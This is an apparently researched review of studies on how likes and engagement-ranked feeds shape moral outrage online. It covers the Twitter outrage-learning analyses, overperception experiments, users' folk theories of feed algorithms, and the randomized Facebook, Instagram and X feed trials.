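To follow outrage through millions of tweets, the researchers needed software that could recognise it. By their definition, a person expresses moral outrage if they believe someone has violated their morals, feel an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt, and respond with blame or a wish to punish. A tweet that expresses only fear or sadness is negative but doesn't count as outrage.

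Brady and colleagues collected 26,000 tweets about five American controversies. Of these, 16,000 concerned the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, in which he faced an accusation of sexual assault. The rest covered controversies such as the 2017 incident in which a passenger was dragged off an overbooked United Airlines plane. Five liberals and five conservatives judged whether each Kavanaugh tweet contained outrage, and experts labelled the remaining 10,000 tweets. The researchers then trained a neural network, which they call the Digital Outrage Classifier, to predict the labels.

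The classifier matched the human label on 75% of the tweets held back for testing. About 44% of all the labelled tweets contained outrage, so labelling every tweet "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time. But people also disagree about what counts as outrage. Replacing one of eight experts with the classifier barely changed the group's reliability score, from 0.88 to 0.87. The classifier also did more than detect negative language, since it matched a standard program for negative sentiment in only 29% of cases.

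### Likes one day, outrage the next

The researchers downloaded the tweet histories of 3,669 people who had tweeted about the Kavanaugh hearings and the same number who had tweeted about the United Airlines incident. They expected the second group to be less politically engaged, and its members were less ideologically extreme. The two samples contained 12.7 million tweets in total.

The researchers counted each person's outraged tweets per day and added up the likes and shares those tweets received. They then tested whether that total predicted how much outrage the same person expressed the next day. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted that day, their number of followers, and how many of their tweets contained links or pictures. They also adjusted for the past week's outrage and the feedback it received, because someone in the middle of an argument may be angry for several days.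 They adjusted for feedback on the person's other tweets as well, since people tend to tweet more of everything when they get more likes.

In both samples, people expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets drew more likes and shares. If someone usually got 5 likes and shares per tweet and then got 10 for an outraged one, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Someone who normally wrote one outraged tweet a day would write about one extra for every 33 to 50 days on which this happened.

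Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect can become notable over time and across a whole network. If a person's likes double once and stay there, the estimate implies about 2% to 3% more outrage, with no further rise each day. The effect would compound only if the likes kept doubling. Ten doublings, from 5 likes to 5,120, would predict 22% to 34% more outrage if each doubling had the same effect. Few ordinary users get that many likes, although the researchers note that political leaders and others with large followings could see jumps much bigger than a doubling.

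The estimate may also be too low for newcomers, because it averages over people who had been tweeting for anything from a month to many years. Those who had been tweeting longer responded less to recent likes, as one would expect if they had done most of their learning early.

The researchers also tested a central idea of the learning model, that people respond to surprises. They compared each day's feedback on outrage with the average for the previous seven days. When feedback was better than usual, people in both samples went on to express more outrage. Worse feedback than usual had no consistent effect across the samples. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice the likes they receive more readily than the ones they don't. If so, it may be easier to teach people to express outrage by giving them likes than to get them to stop by withholding likes.

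The same analysis, applied to negative sentiment in general rather than moral outrage, gave a smaller effect in the Kavanaugh sample and none in the United Airlines sample. Likes therefore predicted later outrage more reliably than later negativity in general.

### What other people's posts teach

People learn how to behave in a network from the likes they receive and from what others post. In reinforcement learning, also called reward learning, Maria complains again because her first complaint got many likes. In norm learning, she sees in her feed that her neighbours are all writing angrily about the buses and concludes that people talk this way here. She may then write an angry post before she has received any likes for one. A ranked feed can affect both kinds of learning because it influences how many people see Maria's posts and which of her neighbours' posts she sees.

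To look for norm learning on Twitter, Brady and colleagues estimated the political positions of about 27 million accounts that followed, or were followed by, the people in their samples. As they expected, people whose networks were further to the left or right expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for how extreme those people were themselves.

Likes also had less influence on people in ideologically extreme networks. Brady and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People who see outrage all day may already know that their network approves of it, so they learn little from another twenty likes. Or they may have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that they take little notice of the response. How extreme a person's own views were made no reliable difference to how they responded to likes. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* therefore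 misreports the result when it says that politically moderate users learned the most. The stronger response was among people with moderate networks, whatever their own views.

The Twitter evidence for norm learning is indirect. Brady and colleagues did not measure how much outrage each network contained, because classifying the full histories of 27 million accounts would have taken too much computing. People who were already angry may also have chosen extreme networks. The researchers think people probably both choose their networks and learn from them, and they ran experiments to separate the two.

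### Two experiments with a made-up network

Each experiment had 120 participants, all liberal because the tweets took liberal positions. They joined an invented Twitter network and scrolled through 12 real tweets on subjects such as immigration and Donald Trump's first impeachment. A randomly chosen group saw a feed in which nine of the tweets expressed outrage, with about 250 likes on each outraged tweet and about 25 on each of the others. The other group saw only neutral tweets.

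Participants then made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same subject. Each time, they retweeted one and immediately saw how many likes it got. The researchers had set these numbers in advance, but participants believed the likes came from earlier participants. More likes could earn them a larger bonus payment. The better-rewarded kind of tweet got a high number of likes four times out of five, so participants needed a few choices to work out which kind it was.

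In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes whichever feed people had seen. In the second, tweets earned more likes if they matched the feed, so people who had seen neutral tweets earned more by choosing neutral ones.

| Experiment | Feed seen first | Tweets that earned more likes | Odds on the first choice | Rise in the odds of picking the rewarded kind, per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
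| First | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 4.9 to 1 for outrage | 4% |
| First | Neutral | Outraged | 1.7 to 1 for neutral | 10% |
| Second | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 5.4 to 1 for outrage | 3% |
| Second | Neutral | Neutral | 1.5 to 1 for neutral | 6% |

The first choice shows the effect of the feed alone, because nobody had yet received any likes. Later choices also show the effect of the likes. In the first experiment, the odds imply that 83% of the people who had seen the outraged feed chose outrage first, compared with 37% of those who had seen the neutral one. If the odds kept rising at the rates in the table, these figures would reach about 94% and 90% by the thirtieth choice, so the likes would nearly close the gap between the groups.

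As on Twitter, likes changed behaviour less among people surrounded by outrage. This may be partly because they already chose outrage five times out of six at the start, so they had little left to learn.

The people who earned likes for neutral tweets learned to choose them more often, so likes can encourage calm as well as outrage, depending on what the audience rewards. The best evidence that the likes caused the change comes from the two groups that saw a neutral feed, because one learned to prefer outrage and the other learned to avoid it. These groups were in separate experiments with different participants, so the evidence is a little weaker than it would be from a single experiment that randomly assigned both the feed and the reward.

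The experiments show that people can learn this, but under conditions that made learning unusually easy. The researchers told participants to work out what the network liked and gave them a reason to earn as many likes as possible. High rewards were typically ten times as large as low ones. Participants retweeted other people's words and had no reputation to lose. On a real platform, someone who might get twenty extra likes for a furious post also has to consider what their sister or employer will think of it.

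### Other explanations for the Twitter result

Nobody assigned likes at random in the Twitter data, so something else may have caused both the likes and the later outrage. A bus strike, for example, could bring Maria's angry posts more likes and also give her more to be angry about.

Brady and colleagues repeated their analysis with an adjustment for events that affected all users on a given day, and the result held. That adjustment would account for a national scandal, but not for a strike in one town or a quarrel within one group of friends. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter in the United States during 2020, and drew in people who were not already inclined to hostility. This doesn't contradict the learning result, because an event can explain why the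 whole platform became angrier in a certain week while likes explain why one person changed more than another. But the influence of events makes it harder to attribute a rise of 2% or 3% to likes.

The study also did not observe how Twitter ranked tweets or how many people saw each one. Brady and colleagues reason that a feed algorithm can influence what people express because it affects how many likes a post gets. This argument is plausible, but it combines their result with other research on how algorithms distribute posts. Their data cannot show how much of the reward came from the algorithm.

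The classifier is another source of error, because software that judges a tweet by its words can mistake quotation or irony for outrage. It might count a tweet that quotes an angry neighbour to mock him, or one that jokingly calls a friend's burnt cake an absolute disgrace. Random mistakes of this kind would mostly make a real effect look smaller, so the true figure could be higher than 3%. But mistakes could also create a false effect. If the classifier counts sarcasm as outrage, people who become more sarcastic because it earns them likes will seem to have learned to express more outrage.

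The classifier's mistakes also matter more in ordinary tweets than in the controversies that supplied its training data. Suppose that 100 of someone's 1,000 tweets express outrage, and that the classifier is right about 75% of those tweets and 75% of the rest. It would correctly flag 75 outraged tweets and wrongly flag 225 others, so three-quarters of the tweets it flagged would not express outrage. The real error rates may differ, but Brady and colleagues caution that their estimates of change over time are probably more accurate than any single estimate of how much outrage there is.

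They also caution that everyone in their samples had tweeted during an episode of public outrage, even if not all of them had expressed outrage themselves. People who use Twitter only to follow football or share recipes might respond differently.

### Misjudging how outraged other people are

The 2021 study measured the outrage people expressed, not what they felt, and readers may misjudge those feelings. If people think others are angrier than they really are, they may overestimate how welcome angry posts would be. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) compared what people who posted said they felt with what readers thought they felt.

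In 2020, the researchers used the classifier to find new tweets about American political controversies that almost certainly did, or almost certainly did not, express outrage. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they messaged its author to ask how outraged and how happy the author had felt while writing it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Democrats and Republicans then read the tweets without the authors' names or pictures and guessed the authors' answers on the same scale.

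Readers overestimated tweet authors' outrage by 0.59 points in the first study, with 133 authors, and by 0.58 in the second, with 200. In a third study, 350 new readers saw the second set of tweets and overestimated outrage by 0.62 points. Readers did not significantly misjudge happiness in any of the studies. People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and explains about 4% of the differences between readers.

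The gap may partly come from which people replied about their tweets and how they answered. Only 6% of the people messaged in the first study replied, and 16% in the second. Those who replied had expressed slightly less outrage in their past tweets than comparison groups. Some may have played down their anger to a stranger from a university. Some may also have calmed down before they answered, since the typical reply took 106 minutes in the first study and 25 in the second.

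Authors might also exaggerate their outrage because likes have taught them to. If so, readers should misjudge the most heavily rewarded authors by the widest margin. The researchers found no such pattern, but readers' own social media use did predict the error. They conclude that readers' expectations are an important part of the explanation but say they could not fully separate the two causes.

#### From a misreading to a norm

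Readers who overestimate other people's anger could come to see outrage as normal. For example, Maria might read ten posts and take each author to be angrier than they are. She concludes that the whole network is furious, decides that an angry post would fit in, and writes one. In two further experiments, Brady and colleagues tested the middle steps, the conclusion about the network and the judgment that an angry post would fit in.

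The researchers built two simulated feeds of ten tweets from the earlier studies. One feed contained tweets that readers had badly misjudged, and the other contained tweets they had judged more accurately. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported very little outrage, between 1.2 and 1.4 on average. Participants saw only tweets from their own political side.

In the first experiment, with 523 people, those who saw the misjudged tweets rated the network's overall outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 in the other group. The 5.82 rating was also higher than the average of 5.30 that earlier readers gave the same tweets one at a time. People seem to have given extra weight to the angriest-looking posts when they judged the network as a whole.

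The second experiment, with 1,013 people, tested whether this impression affected beliefs about what was appropriate to post. Participants who saw the misjudged tweets rated new outraged tweets, relative to neutral ones, as more appropriate for the network than the other group did (a difference of 0.43 SD). They also guessed that the network's members would rate the other party at 16 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while the other group guessed 48.

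Participants judged what would be appropriate for other people to post but did not write anything, so the experiment did not test whether such beliefs change what people post. Brady and colleagues suggest that people may express more anger than they feel to fit in. They also suggest that moderates may go quiet because they think they are outnumbered, which would make a feed angrier without anyone learning to write angrier posts.

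These effect sizes are also hard to apply to real feeds. The misjudged tweets had an average error of about 4 points and the comparison tweets about 1.5, a difference of roughly 2.6 points. That is more than four times the typical error of 0.6 in the field studies, so an ordinary feed would presumably distort people's impressions much less.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data and found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the three field studies, but still reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it. Because the reanalysis used the same participants and tweets, it cannot show whether the effects would appear with new ones.

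### Later studies on other platforms

Direct repeats of the 2021 Twitter analysis are hard to find, especially in languages other than English. Its classifier was trained on American political tweets, and Brady and colleagues warn that it may work less well on other topics and platforms. A later study by some of the same researchers (McLoughlin, Brady and Crockett, 2024) covered Facebook as well as Twitter, but it examined how outrage helps misinformation to spread, not how people learn to express outrage. Most of the other relevant studies measure hate or toxicity, which overlap with moral outrage but can occur without any moral complaint, just as people can express outrage without being abusive.

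The closest match comes from X, where Jiang, Luceri and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million tweets by about 3,000 anti-immigrant users. According to an article by USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, their study, *Social approval and network homophily as motivators of online toxicity*, found that people's posts became more toxic after they received more approval, especially retweets, and less toxic when they received less approval than they could expect. The learning model predicts this decrease, which the 2021 study did not find consistently. But the 2024 sample is much narrower, so the result may not apply to people who are not already hostile. Yotam Shmargad and colleagues found a similar pattern in newspaper comment sections, where people who received upvotes on antisocial comments became more likely to post others, according to The Conversation's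 *Online likes for toxic social media posts*.

On Gab, a platform with a large amount of hate speech, the pattern was nearly the reverse. In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed the users who wrote a thousand hateful posts through about 1.2 million later ones. Toxicity fell in the short term after likes, approving replies or no response at all. Dislikes preceded more hateful posts, both immediately and over the next three months.

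Some of the fall in toxicity may be a statistical effect. The researchers started from hateful posts, and someone's next post after an especially hateful one will usually be milder. That could explain why toxicity fell both with likes and without any response, but not why it rose after dislikes. Some people may take disapproval as a challenge, or the most hateful users may attract the most dislikes. Likes were also common on Gab and dislikes rare, so people there may have learned little from a like, as seemed to be the case in Twitter's more extreme networks.

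A Reddit study also challenges the reward explanation. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examined users after a large wave of bans. Some became more toxic, but other users did not reward them with extra approval. If they had been looking for approval, their toxicity should have faded, but overall toxicity stayed flat for seven months. The paper suggests that some of these people may enjoy provoking others, in which case likes do not measure what rewards them.

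Approval on Reddit can also encourage better posts. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) examined 11 million posts over four months. People who had received positive feedback posted about 2% more often per day than similar people who had not, and their posts earned 57% higher scores and about 2% fewer removals per day. This result fits the experiment in which likes taught people to choose neutral tweets.

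Other evidence suggests that hostility may depend less on likes than on who is posting. A survey across several countries, *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. People who are already hostile offline don't need likes to learn it, though likes could still make them post more often. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test causes.

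Behaviour can also change over the years on a site that barely uses likes. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, examined nearly 500 million comments posted on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before about 2013, people on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, and afterwards they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia's discussion pages have no engagement-ranked feed or like counts, so likes and ranking cannot explain the change there. A similar cause outside the platforms may also account for some of the change on Reddit.

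## What do ordinary users believe about the feed, and do they post to please it?

Likes can change what people post without their noticing, but people also have beliefs about how the feed works, and some deliberately act on them. Someone who thinks comments push a post up the feed may comment on their own photos, whether or not it works. One experiment found that people change how they react to content when they think an algorithm will learn from their reactions. There is less evidence that ordinary users change what they write, and it comes mostly from interviews.

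### Finding out that the feed is filtered

Researchers call a user's informal belief about how the feed works a folk theory. They often collect these theories by asking people to explain what they see in their own feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas that roughly matched the US population by gender, age, race and social class. The researchers asked them whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feeds. Of the 40, 25 did not know that Facebook filtered posts. Those 25 thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

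That figure is out of date. Social Science Space, a website about social research, dates the study to between April and November 2013, and the 2018 paper *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* describes such unawareness as a thing of the past.

Eslami and colleagues then showed each participant everything their friends had posted that week beside the posts Facebook had put in their feed. Some participants had believed that friends who never appeared had stopped posting or left Facebook. Others had mistaken a friend's absence from the feed for a sign that the friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them.

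The 15 participants who knew about the filtering had mostly worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything their friends posted. In this small sample, people who posted were more likely to know about the filtering. All 15 wrote posts at least occasionally, and none of the participants who only read posts knew. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached.

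### How theories form and change

Once people know that a feed is ranked, they guess at the rules. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) describes two theories that Eslami and colleagues found in later work on Facebook. Under the "Global Popularity Theory", a post's chance of appearing depends mainly on its likes and comments. Under the "Eye of Providence" theory, Facebook watches everything its users do. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), who found their feeds emotionally taxing, believed that algorithms treat all content as emotionally equal and that the feeds exploited their interactions. They also feared that reacting to posts about mental health could reveal more about them than they intended.

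People pick up theories about the feed from their own experience and from each other. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), which examines how fans organize to influence algorithms, calls the sharing of these theories "algorithmic gossip" and describes users revising their beliefs as the feed's behaviour changes. But people sometimes hold several conflicting theories at once, or keep one that the feed has contradicted, according to earlier research reviewed in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026).

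The media scholar Taina Bucher (2016) uses "algorithmic imaginary" to mean the ways people imagine and experience algorithms, and what those ideas lead them to do. She argues that this imaginary helps shape Facebook's algorithm. A belief that changes what someone clicks also changes the data the ranking learns from, even if the belief is false.

### Acting on a theory as a reader and as an author

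People can act on a folk theory by changing their reactions to posts to get a better feed, which affects the data that trains the ranking. They can also change their own posts to reach more people, which affects the pool of posts the ranking chooses from.

One participant told Eslami and colleagues about sometimes avoiding interaction with people to see less of them in the feed. Beliefs about the feed can also affect what people post. Another participant suggested that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends' feeds, and participants who believed this might comment on their own posts. Eslami and colleagues also cite a study of teenagers who thought Facebook favoured posts containing commercial keywords, and so added product names to their own. Users can also choose when to post, add tags, ask a question to draw replies, or misspell a word that might trip a moderation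 filter.

Learning about the filter prompted more of this behaviour. Two to six months after the interviews, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Twenty-one had begun trying to influence what they saw, mainly by changing settings or interacting differently with friends. One had become choosier about liking posts because of the effect on the feed. Only a few had tried to get their own posts seen more widely, for instance by liking those posts themselves. These are self-reports, and some people who noticed no change may not have replied.

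None of these strategies, such as commenting under one's own holiday picture or including a product name, involved hostility.

### Telling people how the algorithm learns

Interviews can't show whether people behave differently because of what they believe. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

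Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they told a randomly chosen group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it learned. Separately, they promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

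The player chose every song at random, whatever the participants did, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

Participants who heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, about 2.9 more than the group that received no information. Those who heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4, about 3.0 fewer than that group. The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs and to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, as if they were hurrying through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from.

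Participants may simply have done what the instructions hinted at, since someone who has just heard that likes matter will probably press the like button more. Cen and colleagues respond that the listening-time group was told nothing about likes, yet used them less than people who had received no information. Its members seem to have arrived believing that music services learn from likes, and to have dropped that belief for this player. This reply is good but incomplete, because an instruction about listening time may also distract people from the buttons. The promise of recommendations is harder to explain as a hint, because it didn't indicate which actions counted. But it may have made people more interested in the task, and interested people press more buttons.

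The results for listening time were weaker. The researchers expected strategic listeners to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would make their listening times vary more. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the share it classed as strategic varied across them with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree.

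One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't fill up with the same artist. Some opened links in private browsing mode, and one kept several YouTube accounts so that a video from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations.

Nobody sees a like for a song in a music player, but a like on social media is also a message to the person who posted, so people have other reasons to give or withhold one. Cen and colleagues suspect that strategic behaviour is even more common on platforms such as TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm, but their experiment didn't test this. Participants also had nothing to write, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people write posts.

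### What a strategic click does to the ranking

A ranking that learns from engagement treats each reaction as a sign of how much the reader wants that kind of post. Cen and colleagues call a user for whom this is true naive. A naive user chooses whichever reaction is most satisfying at the moment, and a strategic user also counts its expected effect on later recommendations:

naive: choose the reaction with the highest value now

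strategic: choose the reaction with the highest value now + expected value of the later recommendations

Suppose Tom sees a post demanding that cyclists pay road tax. Replying that this is nonsense would give him 3 points of satisfaction, and ignoring the post would give him none. But he believes that if he replies, the next ten posts in his feed will be similar arguments, worth 0.1 points each, instead of his neighbours' posts, worth 0.5 each. Replying is therefore worth 3 + 1 = 4 points in total, and ignoring the post is worth 0 + 5 = 5. If Tom is strategic, he scrolls on because of the effect on his feed, whereas a naive user who was just as annoyed would reply.

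In this case the strategy helps the ranking, because Tom's silence correctly signals that he doesn't want more arguments. In others it misleads. A platform might test a new ranking and find that people like 7 posts in every 100, up from 5 under the old one. But they may have enjoyed only 3 of those posts and liked the other 4, which they felt indifferent about, in the hope of steering the feed back towards what they used to see. The company would then mistake their attempts to correct the new ranking for a preference for it, and adopt the worse ranking. Cen and colleagues warn of this kind of error, though the numbers here are invented.

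Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Users' reactions depend on what they think the algorithm does, so data gathered under one ranking may not reliably predict how the same people would behave under another. Even small changes in wording shifted behaviour in the experiment, so a redesigned button or a news story about the ranking weights could too.

### Clicking on news that nobody wanted

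Reactions can also be a poor basis for ranking posts when people act on impulse. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers judged news quality mainly by how the company NewsGuard rated the reliability of each source.

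Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them any more than with low-quality ones. They mostly blamed the ranking for this gap, saying it prioritized engagement while they cared about quality. One participant had liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many more that they did not want.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a better feed from 15 posts for an invented young activist, undecided voter or conservative. These feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed sorted by the posts' original engagement. They also resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, even though the participants had just clicked on the low-quality posts themselves. The mix of political sources was about as broad as in the engagement feed. By contrast, when Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by stated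 preference, hostile posts from the other side mostly disappeared. But Kim's participants were choosing for somebody else, from a set the researchers had deliberately balanced.

The study covers only 20 people aged 18 to 24, and the researchers selected them because they showed the gap, so it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Dividing coins also encourages respectable answers, and a one-minute timer encourages hasty clicks. The study is more useful for understanding how people explain their behaviour. Participants clicked even though they knew that a click would bring more of the same.

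### Popular beliefs and the released code

Some popular theories can be checked against the formulas Twitter and X have published. The comparison is loose because many of the theories are about Facebook, and a formula without its trained model doesn't fully determine a feed.

| What users believe | How it compares with the published formulas |
|---|---|
| Posts with many likes and comments reach more people | Partly right. Past reactions influence the predictions, but the score itself uses only predicted reactions, and replies count far more than likes. |
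| Interacting with someone brings more of their posts | Right in outline, since the models learn from each reader's past reactions. |
| The feed ignores the emotion behind a reaction | Right about the weights, which are the same for a predicted angry reply and a predicted friendly one. |
| Lingering on a post brings more like it | Apparently wrong for time spent while scrolling in Twitter's 2023 formula, but right for X in August 2026, which gives each predicted second a small weight. |
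| Product names lift a post | Neither formula has a term for them. A trained model could still have learned to link certain words with reactions. |
| Users alone decide what is in their feeds | Wrong. Twitter's and X's ranked feeds also include many posts from strangers. |

Users' beliefs are most accurate about the direction of an effect, such as that interacting with a post brings more like it. They are less accurate about details, and people tend to read the score as a tally of what has already happened to a post, as in the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. A user's theory can also become correct because the platform changes, as happened when X changed how it treats viewing time.

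Popowski and colleagues tested how well people can work out how a feed is ranked by looking at it. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts from Twitter, ordered by one of 25 simulated rankings, without telling them which. After some practice with feedback, participants looked at pairs of new posts and predicted which one the ranking would put higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

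People predicted a ranking well when it followed one familiar idea, such as most likes, most recent or most toxic, and applied it as they would have. They were right 85% of the time for these rankings and 54% for the rest, which included several that mixed likes, views and retweets. None of the rest exceeded 62%. People could also predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality, so complexity was not the obstacle. A real feed follows a familiar idea, engagement, but Popowski and colleagues point out that people can't easily match the weights it uses. Real feeds also differ from one reader to the next, which should make them harder to predict. But users can watch a real feed for years, while participants in this experiment had about twenty minutes.

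Only 11% of participants described a theory that closely matched the ranking they had seen, but 8% predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly with a theory that matched weakly or not at all. People who saw a feed sorted only by likes often talked about retweets, replies and views as well. Popular posts have more of all of these, so people could predict the ranking correctly with a mistaken theory.

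A wrong theory can also survive because the number of likes an ordinary user gets varies so much from day to day. If Maria starts adding a brand name to every post and it does nothing, about half of her posts will still do better than her usual one, and she may remember those. By then the theory has already changed what she writes. The teenagers who added product names did so because they believed Facebook rewarded it, whether or not it did. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* describes a similar effect among readers, who felt more satisfied with their feeds when researchers gave them controls that did nothing.

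Unlike learning by reward, which requires a person to receive some likes first, a folk theory can lead someone to change a post before anyone has seen it. People can also pick up the theory from a friend or a newspaper.

### Believing that outrage spreads

Many users believe that angry posts do well, and of the theories users hold about the feed, this is the one most likely to make feeds angrier. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender and ethnicity. On the whole, respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage, negative posts and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but usually don't. Political views, age, gender and time on social media made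 little difference to these answers.

The belief about divisive posts is roughly correct for Twitter, where Milli and colleagues found that the ranking amplified hostility towards the other side. Respondents' wishes are harder to interpret, because people may say that nuanced posts should spread and then not read them, as Kim's participants did with reliable news.

Some people who think outrage spreads may write more of it if they want a large audience. But most people in the survey disapproved of such posts, and someone who expects a furious complaint about the buses to spread may write a mild one for that reason, or complain to the council instead. The belief could also lead people who dislike outrage to post less, as moderates may do when they think they are outnumbered.

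None of these studies measured whether ordinary users' beliefs about the feed lead them to write more hostile posts. Rathje and colleagues measured beliefs, Cen and colleagues measured reactions to songs, and the posting strategies that Eslami and colleagues recorded were harmless. To test the link, researchers could tell a random group of users that a platform favours replies, tell another group nothing, and compare what the two groups post over the following weeks.

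## What happens to users when the ranking is switched on or off?

Two large experiments assigned people's feeds at random and tracked the results for weeks or months. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, a chronological feed changed what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but not their political attitudes. On X in 2023, turning the ranking off left opinions unchanged, but turning it on shifted some opinions to the right. Turning it on also changed whom people followed, which affects audits that use a chronological feed as their baseline.

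### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues published the first experiment in *Science* in 2023. They worked with researchers at Meta, and 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. A randomly chosen group got a chronological feed, while everyone else kept the usual ranking. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, covering the US presidential election and the dispute over the result. According to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Guess's own school, Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject a research question only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published.

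People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active while there. On both platforms, they saw more political content (about 15% more on Facebook) and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil or hateful content. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have increased the incivility people saw, as the audits found on Twitter and X, while reducing content from untrustworthy sources.

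By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much they dislike the other party) or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Those people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their attitudes did not change either, but they knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content was from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

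One possible reason for the lack of effect is that most people saw little of the worst content under either feed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which covers all active US adults on the two platforms, reports that the average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small group accounted for most of the exposure. When such content is rare, even a large percentage increase adds few posts to a typical feed.

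In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the Election*, Ravi Iyer, who worked on Facebook's social impact for more than four years, and Juliana Schroeder, a psychologist at Berkeley, argue that attitudes were the wrong place to look for an effect (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023). They write that people's views on things they consider important are stable, and that changing one source of information for a few months while every other source stays the same often has no measurable effect. A larger internal Facebook study had also found that big ranking changes did not affect general measures such as well-being. They recommend also asking people about particular posts. Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter and found that people felt slightly worse about the other side after reading posts from the ranked feed. This is compatible with finding no change in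 attitudes, since a post can irritate someone without changing how they answer a survey in December.

Iyer and Schroeder also consider the chronological feed a poor baseline for judging Facebook's ranking. Facebook built its inventory to be ranked, so showing it in date order mixes friends' posts with everything from every Group and Page. A chronological feed containing only friends' original posts would probably have given different results.

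### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ranking changed during Guess and colleagues' experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Their comparison group used the ranked feed, so the changes altered the baseline for judging the chronological feed.

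Bagchi and colleagues checked this with a separate Meta dataset of news links. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, and much of that difference could have come from the emergency measures.

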